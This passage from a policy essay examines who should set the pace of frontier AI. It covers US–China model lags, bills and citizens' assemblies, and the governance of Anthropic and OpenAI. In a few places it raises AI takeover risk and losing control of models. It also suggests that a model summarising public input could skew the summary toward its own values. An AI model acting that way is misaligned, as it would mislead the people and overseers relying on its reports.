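|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months in October | Barry |
| Long tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months in September | Mozilla |

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since, as it will until a better open model appears. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest a growing American lead. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be different.

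The United States has a more comfortable lead in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That advantage could help American companies regain ground lost during a pause, although it hasn't kept Chinese models more than a few months behind.

There is less evidence on what Beijing would accept. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* describes China as promoting cooperation while rejecting the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be prevented from winning. That position leaves open whether China would limit its own models. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour cooperation that slows the leader, so any promise would need verification.

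If China keeps its pace, every month of American delay shortens the American lead by roughly a month. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would leave the United States ahead on any of these estimates. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up the lead unless China also slows down or the American companies' private lead is much longer than the public one. This is the strongest point on Trump's side, and Amodei partly concedes it by including agreements with authoritarian governments in his plan.

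But a short lead is also a reason to use it carefully. If a Chinese company will publish a comparable model within three to seven months, going faster gives the United States only a brief monopoly on each new ability. Those months are also the time available to fix software and prepare defences before anyone can download a model with the same ability. And if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, slower American releases would slow them too.

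The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" also assumes that a lead can be permanent. With ordinary progress, a lead of a few months has to be won again with every release. The lead could become permanent if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the follower never caught up. But Amodei wants to slow down that runaway process, and Huang says people are using the idea of it to frighten the public.

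## The view that the public should decide, by law or through citizens' assemblies

Some critics don't want developers, or a president acting alone, to set the pace, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. In an interview published in October 2026, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may well be right about the trade-off, since medicines and motorways also do some harm, but the complaint is about who decides. It therefore applies just as much to Amodei, who would decide more cautiously.

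### Who is owed a say

The argument for letting the public decide rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A downloadable model could expose Firefox users to attack even if they never agreed to the risk and don't use the model themselves. A surgeon can ask a patient for consent, but a company can't ask eight billion people, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could ever release anything. A share in a collective decision is the nearest substitute for individual consent.

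Taken literally, the principle is too broad. A new restaurant can ruin the one across the street, yet few people think the old restaurant's owner should get a vote on whether it opens. Defenders can narrow the principle to serious risks that people cannot avoid, which is close to the conditions Ovadya and colleagues set for democratic decisions in general. The narrower version fits frontier AI if the dangers are anything like those Amodei describes, but fits badly if Huang is right that there is almost nothing to fear.

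The boundary problem, deciding who counts as affected, is harder to solve because the answer depends partly on what the group goes on to decide. Delaying a model may harm a patient waiting for a medicine, while releasing it may harm a hospital whose computers criminals attack. So nobody can list the affected people before the vote. One solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, but for a general-purpose technology that means more or less everyone alive, as well as people not yet born. Cohen and Suzor also worry that the citizens who do take part will often have neither the mandate nor the competence to speak for those who are absent.

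People who want the public to decide disagree largely about whether it is worse for a body to represent too few of the people affected or to lack the power to enforce its decisions. The US Congress can fine a company or shut down a data centre, but it answers to voters in a country with about 4% of the world's people. An assembly drawn from all of humanity would represent far more of those affected, but it would have no power to fine companies or shut down data centres.

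### Binding law

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, describes the kind of law that could make them do so in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

Congress has often passed vague laws and relied on expert agencies to interpret them. Kornbluh thinks industry influence and slow procedure had weakened this method before the Supreme Court damaged it further. The court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. An AI agency with a vague mandate would therefore probably be about as strict as the current president wanted. Kornbluh proposes that Congress write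 the companies' duties into the statute itself and make each company prove that its model meets safety standards, as a drug maker must for its drugs.

Several American politicians have proposed parts of this:

| Who proposes it | What it would do | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require the largest developers to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models | Models already running |
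| Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | Have testers whom the government assigns check each model, and make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries | Release and broad internal use |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Give expert agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each | Whatever the safeguards cover |
| An expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom of California | Let the state order a dangerous model shut down, and have licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously | Models already running, with oversight throughout |
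| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Research and training |

The Beyer–Jacobs bill would intervene earlier than Amodei's June proposal for a power to test and block models, because it would also apply when a company's own staff start using a model widely.

Kornbluh also wants a default rule to take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline, as Congress provided for hazardous waste. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, a developer could release its model without penalty if government testers ran late. A company would then benefit from an understaffed testing centre, whereas Kornbluh's rule would give it a reason to want the centre well funded. The centre's budget is now about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

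Ordinary citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, so a court could act even if the president preferred not to. This would let people challenge decisions in a way that Trump's approach does not.

Congress could write detailed duties for the wrong dangers. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own safety policy, where trivial requirements took up most of the effort. Kelly's framework partly avoids this risk by leaving the details to technical and security experts, but the details then depend again on agencies that a president can pressure. Kornbluh's deadlines and citizen lawsuits can force an agency to issue a standard, but can't do much to make it a good one.

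Most of these proposals would slow a developer only if it failed a check, but Sanders and Casar want to limit the pace directly. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, usually understood as AI far beyond human ability, along with systems that have certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason states its main objection in the title of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). If the listed traits do cover existing models, the bill would go much further than banning a future technology, because it would also take away products that people already use.

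The bill has not become law. Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. His position is now close to Amodei's proposed speed limit. The two still differ on much else, but a legislator who wants a first limit on pace could start with this overlap. Neither version would bind a Chinese company, so both face the objection that the United States could lose its lead, though that objection is strongest against an open-ended pause.

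### A witness that rivals could trust

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, discusses on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) why AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to technical experts, the companies or elected officials, even if the officials are willing to act. She proposes citizens' assemblies instead. By 2023 the OECD had counted close to 600 deliberations among randomly selected people over two decades, most of them on local or national questions.

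Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, apply the idea to the pace of AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the chief executives can't end the race by agreement among themselves, because Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials then use China as their main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang believe that each side would do better from a shared slowdown than from a dangerous lead, if it could trust the others to keep to it (game theorists call this a stag hunt). The rivals would then need assurance that the others are slowing down too, rather than a world government to force them, and that assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible.

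Embedded evaluators can partly verify that a company has slowed down. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the thresholds the evaluators apply. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to slow down because METR reports that Anthropic has done so, and the Chinese government has even less. Landemore and Tang propose using a citizens' assembly as a witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments. Few of its members would own shares in a leading laboratory, and none would be responsible for keeping a country ahead.

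Assembly members chosen by lot can't tell from a data centre's records how fast a model is improving, so they would still depend on evaluators for their facts. The assembly could make the evaluators more credible by appointing them and setting the thresholds itself, since they would then no longer answer to the company they were inspecting. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to let the evaluators in. A government that distrusts its rival may also suspect the rival of pressuring assembly members from the rival's own country.

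Landemore has described in two other proposals how a global assembly might work. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) want the process to be commissioned by the United Nations, which they consider the most likely source of worldwide legitimacy. Separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, would design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between the Global North and South. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and local assemblies would turn these into policies.

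By August 2026 Landemore doubted that there was time to do all this first. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with the fastest method and adding slower ones as time allows:

| Stage | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | Users of services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, who answer questions from the models | Within months, a draft on what AI should do and never do |
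| Online deliberation | People who talk to each other live, with AI facilitators | A fuller text that tests and corrects the first |
| Assemblies and referendums | Citizens in every country and region, then a global assembly | A final text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

The UN would convene the final assembly so that technology companies would not control a process they had started. Landemore calls the result a global constitution for AI. No court could enforce it, and she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but many signatories regularly violate.

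A constitution that defines what AI is for would not by itself set a pace, because a company could pursue the approved purposes as fast as it liked. To slow development, the assembly would also have to decide which abilities should trigger a halt, how long it should last, and who could end it. The assembly could take up those questions, but they are more technical, and the answers would cost the companies much more.

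### What companies have asked the public

Landemore regards the companies' own experiments as proof that consultation on a large scale is possible. The main ones are these:

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods for gathering public views on AI |
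| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project | A survey sent to 1,000 Americans | The risks of AI |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Roughly 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope to use it for |

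The list of subjects does not include when to train or release a model. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, points out that OpenAI's grant programme was purely advisory and unconnected to the company's main decisions on release. But in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI tells Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy.

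Landemore notes that the model Anthropic trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard model. The Odyssean Institute is more critical of the rules themselves, which included "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for telling participants too little about how language models work. The practice of asking the public for rules did not last. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

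Meta's case is similar. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the company's 2022 forum. Three years later, the lab's associate director wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) that reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines was a reminder of how often a small group still makes such rules behind closed doors.

Companies have a commercial reason to ask the public about a chatbot's behaviour and avoid asking about the timing of development. A company can train a new rule into a chatbot fairly cheaply, but a three-month delay would lose it revenue and perhaps its lead. Cohen and Suzor observe that firms may leave contentious matters off the agenda, intentionally or not, and limit the public to the options that least disturb their commercial aims. On the scale from L0 to L5, these consultations reach L1 at best, and on the pace of development they stay at L0.

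A company could choose to give the public real power. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests a council of experts and members of the public with a seat on the company's board. It also suggests a golden share, which would let an outside body "pull the emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specified ways. If the specified violations included training a model without adequate safeguards, the holder could stop a training run, which no consultation so far could have done. The company would have to give up that power voluntarily. Another option is to put the company under a permanent trust bound to its mission. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that investors are wary of such trusts, and that a company that waits too long may be unable to adopt one without upsetting powerful stakeholders.

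### Expertise and speed

Supporters of citizens' assemblies expect ordinary people to be able to judge AI policy much as a jury weighs DNA evidence. Jurors don't need to know how to run the test, because experts explain it and lawyers challenge their explanations. Tang describes a good example from Taiwan, where text messages sent to 200,000 random phone numbers asked what should be done about AI-generated scam adverts that impersonated Jensen Huang. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who matched the country's demographics. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. They wanted unsigned adverts to be labelled as probable scams, platforms to pay for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and services that refused to comply to have their connections slowed. About 85% of the assembly agreed, and a law passed with support from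 several parties. Tang reports that impersonation adverts on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94% by 2025.

Tang organised the exercise, so is not a neutral judge of it, and other things may have contributed to the fall. Scam adverts are an easier subject than frontier AI, because everyone can recognise the harm and hardly anyone defends it. Still, the participants quickly came up with specific rules for a technical problem.

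*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a sensible division of labour. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and they can review after an incident whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialised knowledge and speed, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand.

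That doesn't work neatly for pace, because Huang and Amodei differ mostly over how dangerous AI is, and a few hundred citizens can't settle a factual dispute by consulting their values. They could, however, adopt a rule that a developer must stop if independent evaluators put the chance of losing control of its model above a figure the citizens choose. The evaluators' estimate will often be poor. METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic has sped up, and a speedup is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

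Slowness is a more serious problem for a global assembly than for a national one. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. If he is right, a process that needs assemblies in every country will finish too late, and Congress may also act too late. Landemore's first stage could produce a draft in time, but it involves the least deliberation of the three. The best reply is that an assembly doesn't have to meet for each model. Once it has set conditions for training and release, somebody else can apply them in days, as a building inspector applies a code that took years to write.

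### Power and the people who organise assemblies

A global citizens' assembly on climate change has already been tried. In 2021 the members of the Global Assembly wrote a People's Declaration and presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. They ratified the final text by majority vote on 18 December, about a month after the conference ended. One lesson, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), is that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. Carnegie recommends working with decision-makers, the media and social movements to create that pressure.

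Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion did much better. Referendums followed both, and Ireland changed its constitution. The assemblies' recommendations had force because a state put them to its voters. No state can do that for the whole world, so Landemore proposes instead that countries and companies that stay out could lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on computing power and chips, and diplomatic credibility. That might well persuade a country that depends on imported chips, but it would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, was still only recommending this to the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026.

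People would also have reason to try to control an assembly that had power, and whoever organises it chooses the question, the speakers and the facilitators. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's book on citizen rule, accepts that assemblies helped Irish politicians to overcome inertia. In France, he writes, President Macron used them, without success, to try to get round the yellow-vest protesters' veto on green fuel taxes. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, predicts that some governments will resist inviting speakers who worry about AI safety, but that they would find it harder to refuse a speaker the participants had asked for. That is a guess, but giving participants the right to call witnesses would be a simple safeguard.

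AI companies would have another way to influence the result if their models ran the consultation. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. A model that summarises millions of answers could skew the summary towards its own values without anyone intending it. Landemore suggests using several models, so that there is a record of where they disagree, but concedes that a small number of laboratories would still control them. Since the plan is ultimately meant to constrain those laboratories, this weakness is a good reason to keep the AI-run draft non-binding.

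Random selection can also still produce an unrepresentative assembly. Most of the people Tang texted did not volunteer, and a lottery among volunteers can match the population's mix of ages and regions while still favouring people with strong views or free time. Cohen and Suzor warn that deliberation can hide this exclusion, because a consensus among those present looks like agreement among everyone.

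### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects this approach in "Against 'Democratizing AI'". In a passage that the Odyssean Institute quotes, he calls broad public participation in AI "resource intensive" and "morally myopic", and the wrong kind of response in both theory and practice. He instead wants the administrative and executive bodies that already make and apply decisions to become more democratic.

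Every assembly takes money and the time of its members and the experts who brief them, and the same money could hire inspectors for an agency that has hardly any. A majority can also overlook a harm that falls mainly on a minority. Cohen and Suzor argue similarly that when companies poll their users, most people may share an interest in freedom from harassment and still fail to notice a threat that only one group experiences. Courts and constitutional rights exist partly to correct majorities on such matters, but an assembly that meets for a few weekends has no comparable safeguard.

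Himmelreich's criticism applies most strongly to the companies' consultations, which asked thousands of people how chatbots should behave but left every decision with the company. The Odyssean Institute uses the criticism to argue that participation is symbolic unless it comes with real authority. It applies less to Kornbluh's statute, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends.

Himmelreich's objection only partly succeeds against Landemore and Tang. His remedy assumes a public body whose decisions can be made more democratic, but for the pace of frontier AI the United States has little more than a small testing centre and a president who can improvise with export controls. Even an excellent American agency would owe nothing to an Indian or Brazilian whom an American model put at risk. A country could partly meet his objection by giving an assembly one narrow task, such as choosing how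 much risk is acceptable, and legally requiring its regulator to apply the answer. People abroad would still have no vote, but the regulator could have a duty to count harm to them.

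## Who holds the vote inside the companies

Until a legislature acts, a frontier developer slows down only if its chief executive wants to or somebody can outvote or dismiss the chief executive. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders have that power because they own shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements.

| Company | Who has the last word | Where the power comes from |
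|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes, with less than 15% of the shares |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes between them |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Shares with extra votes; he had about 79% of the votes before SpaceX absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026 |
| OpenAI | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The right to appoint and remove every director of the company |
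| Anthropic | Seven co-founders and a trust | 50.1% of the general vote for the founders, and four of seven board seats for the trust |

Zuckerberg and Musk can each replace a board that tries to dismiss them, and so can Page and Brin if they vote together. The head of Google DeepMind, who broadly agreed with Amodei in September, works for Alphabet and has no such protection. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

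Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* gives the usual argument for extra votes, which is that they protect founders from shareholders who want quick profits. This could help safety, because a founder could insist on six more months of testing even if every other shareholder objected. It could also allow a founder to skip the testing despite the same opposition.

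### Anthropic's founders and its trust

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it divided control between its founders and a trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Anthropic can't dilute that vote by issuing more stock. By Lichtenberg's share counts, the co-founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

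Four of the seven founders can together control the Class F share. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds a single share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, and that the founders elect the other three through their share. The trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal and choose new trustees themselves.

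The trustees couldn't order Amodei to stop a training run they thought was too dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, who could then use their majority to overrule Amodei or dismiss him. This could work for a lasting disagreement about the company's direction, but it would probably be too slow to stop a run due to start next week.

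The trust's majority also depends on keeping all four of its board seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the board's membership shortly before the listing. One of the trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, so Amodei's side had the advantage, at least until the trust filled the seat.

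*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders, together with employees, can also overrule the trust. Anthropic is giving its other employees Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described the plan as a tie-breaker for some corporate issues. The trust has had a check on it from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, explained that a large majority of stockholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The new arrangement gives much of that safeguarding role to people who work at Anthropic.

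Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks much more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its membership supports him. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company intends the trustees to have, yet none of the four made a career in it. They may still be good judges of when to distrust a chief executive, which takes independence more than technical knowledge.

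### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In OpenAI's conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes more from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors than from the size of its stake.

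OpenAI negotiated the conversion with the elected attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Under their conditions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

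The duty to consider only the mission is stronger than anything in Anthropic's legal form, which allows directors to balance safety against profit. The committee can also act more directly than Anthropic's trustees, as its two requests for a delay show, but its power to halt applies only at release.

At the time of the conversion, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so overruling the company would mostly have meant directors overruling their own decisions. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, had no seat on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026). He and Idan Reiter have studied companies that give a guardian of their mission power over investors. Fortune counts only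 three that have tried this in a for-profit structure: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, where it failed.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, and it used it.

- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard only shortly before the public did.
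- **The weekend.** Investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory of their own.
- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.
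- **Tuesday 21 November.** The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and two newcomers joined the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, on a new board.

Nobody used legal authority to overrule OpenAI's directors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and investors had no vote on its members. But OpenAI's staff could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them. If the board had held firm, it might have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly all the staff.

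The staff's motives are hard to separate. Many were loyal to Altman, but employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. The board made things worse by giving no details of its accusation, which left employees to weigh it against what they knew of Altman.

This dispute didn't test whether a board can stop a frontier developer for the sake of safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Former directors gave a similar account at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where, Fortune reports, they testified that Altman had misled them. A board that could show its staff evidence of a dangerous model might keep many more of them, but it would have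 to do so within days, before another company offered them jobs.

The same coalition could win at Anthropic with less open conflict. If trust-elected directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders and the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did, but Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests they could also use their votes. Anthropic's protection against outside investors is much stronger than OpenAI's was in 2023, but its protection against its own insiders may be weaker.

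### Staff who want to go slower

In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their chief executive. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that called for pacing frontier AI development. That demand was much harder to meet because the companies compete with each other, so one that gave in to its own staff would still face rivals that hadn't.

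OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang suggests that employees who dissent can lose their jobs, although the facts are in dispute. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. All three worked on safety or alignment and were dismissed around the start of October. Balesni had helped to investigate the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

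Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing confidential information. Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she couldn't get IT to remove that access afterwards. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also says it agrees with their recommendations and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

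An outsider can't tell who is right without the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially secrets that could help an attacker. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether the three had broken them, and chose what to disclose about the case. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

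On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the internal discussions, according to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. The sources describe a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to move. Some experts think humans can keep control of even much more capable models, while others want to pause training. The interviews are enough to show serious disagreement, but not how many employees are on each side, partly because people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist.

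Staff are still one of the few groups that could slow a developer from inside, because they are hard to replace and see the models before anyone else. Companies could give them formal power. The Collective Intelligence Project cites Germany, where workers elect members of company boards, and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary stock. It also warns that staff may not act in the public interest when a small group of them stands to make a great deal of money, and the events at OpenAI in 2023 lend some support to that warning.

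Anthropic's Class E shares are a small step in this direction, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses them. The rule is understandable for a company with secrets to protect, but it means that someone who resigns over safety and goes to work for a rival no longer has a vote on what Anthropic does.

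### Suppliers and investors without votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, and neither can vote on general matters. Alongside its listing, Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these companies sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, and Google also competes with it.

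Microsoft's role in 2023 suggests that shares without votes can still give investors influence. At Anthropic, suppliers' strongest rights come from contracts. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of rent for chips. Rijo reports that this debt normally carries 9% annual interest, but 13% if Anthropic takes it on during a "breach period" under the contract. Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and started using AMD's chips.

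These terms make speed more profitable, though none of them sets a release date. A company that delays a model by six months earns less in the meantime, and may then miss a revenue target that would have given it cheaper financing. Anthropic has blacked out the revenue targets in the public contracts, so outsiders can't work out how long a delay would cause it to miss one. Zinner notes that suppliers may hold these rights without having used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

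Anthropic looks fairly safe from such pressure during a short pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that the share sales added about $117 billion. Payments of about $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic also has other costs, but it could probably stop training for a few months and still pay its suppliers. The listing also reduced the suppliers' leverage, because Google and AMD paid cash for shares that replaced $12.5 billion of conditional financing.

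But a slowdown of a year or two could make it hard for Anthropic to meet commitments it made on the expectation of fast growth. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on the October filing. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, spread over many years. If revenue fell short, the company would have to renegotiate with its suppliers or raise more money, and either would give outsiders a chance to set terms.

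Anthropic's founders could still choose to accept that cost, since no investor can outvote them. Mowshowitz finds little sign in the filing that they intend to. In his reading, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its models only if the industry does so together, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that after the listing, Amodei promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, and said Anthropic would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough of safety and human control. Public shareholders don't have enough votes to force him to keep or break that promise.

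### The four tests inside the companies

Every company fails on authorisation, some worse than others. Shareholders put the founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX in charge by buying stock on the founders' terms. Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors. OpenAI comes closer, because two elected attorneys general negotiated its structure and their conditions put safety above profit. But they were deciding how a charity could reorganise its business, and nobody had elected them to decide how fast AI should advance.

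Whether the public is included depends on the goodwill of the people in charge. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI must consider the people their conduct affects, but the directors decide what those people's interests are and how much they count. Neither board has a seat reserved for the public. Employees have some influence, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they are also among those who gain most when the share price rises.

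Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose, but those suing must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. A pension fund could easily meet that condition at Anthropic. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the harm, but would have to buy enough shares before suing to enforce the company's mission. Shareholders who qualify would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to strike a balance, and courts generally defer to directors on business decisions.

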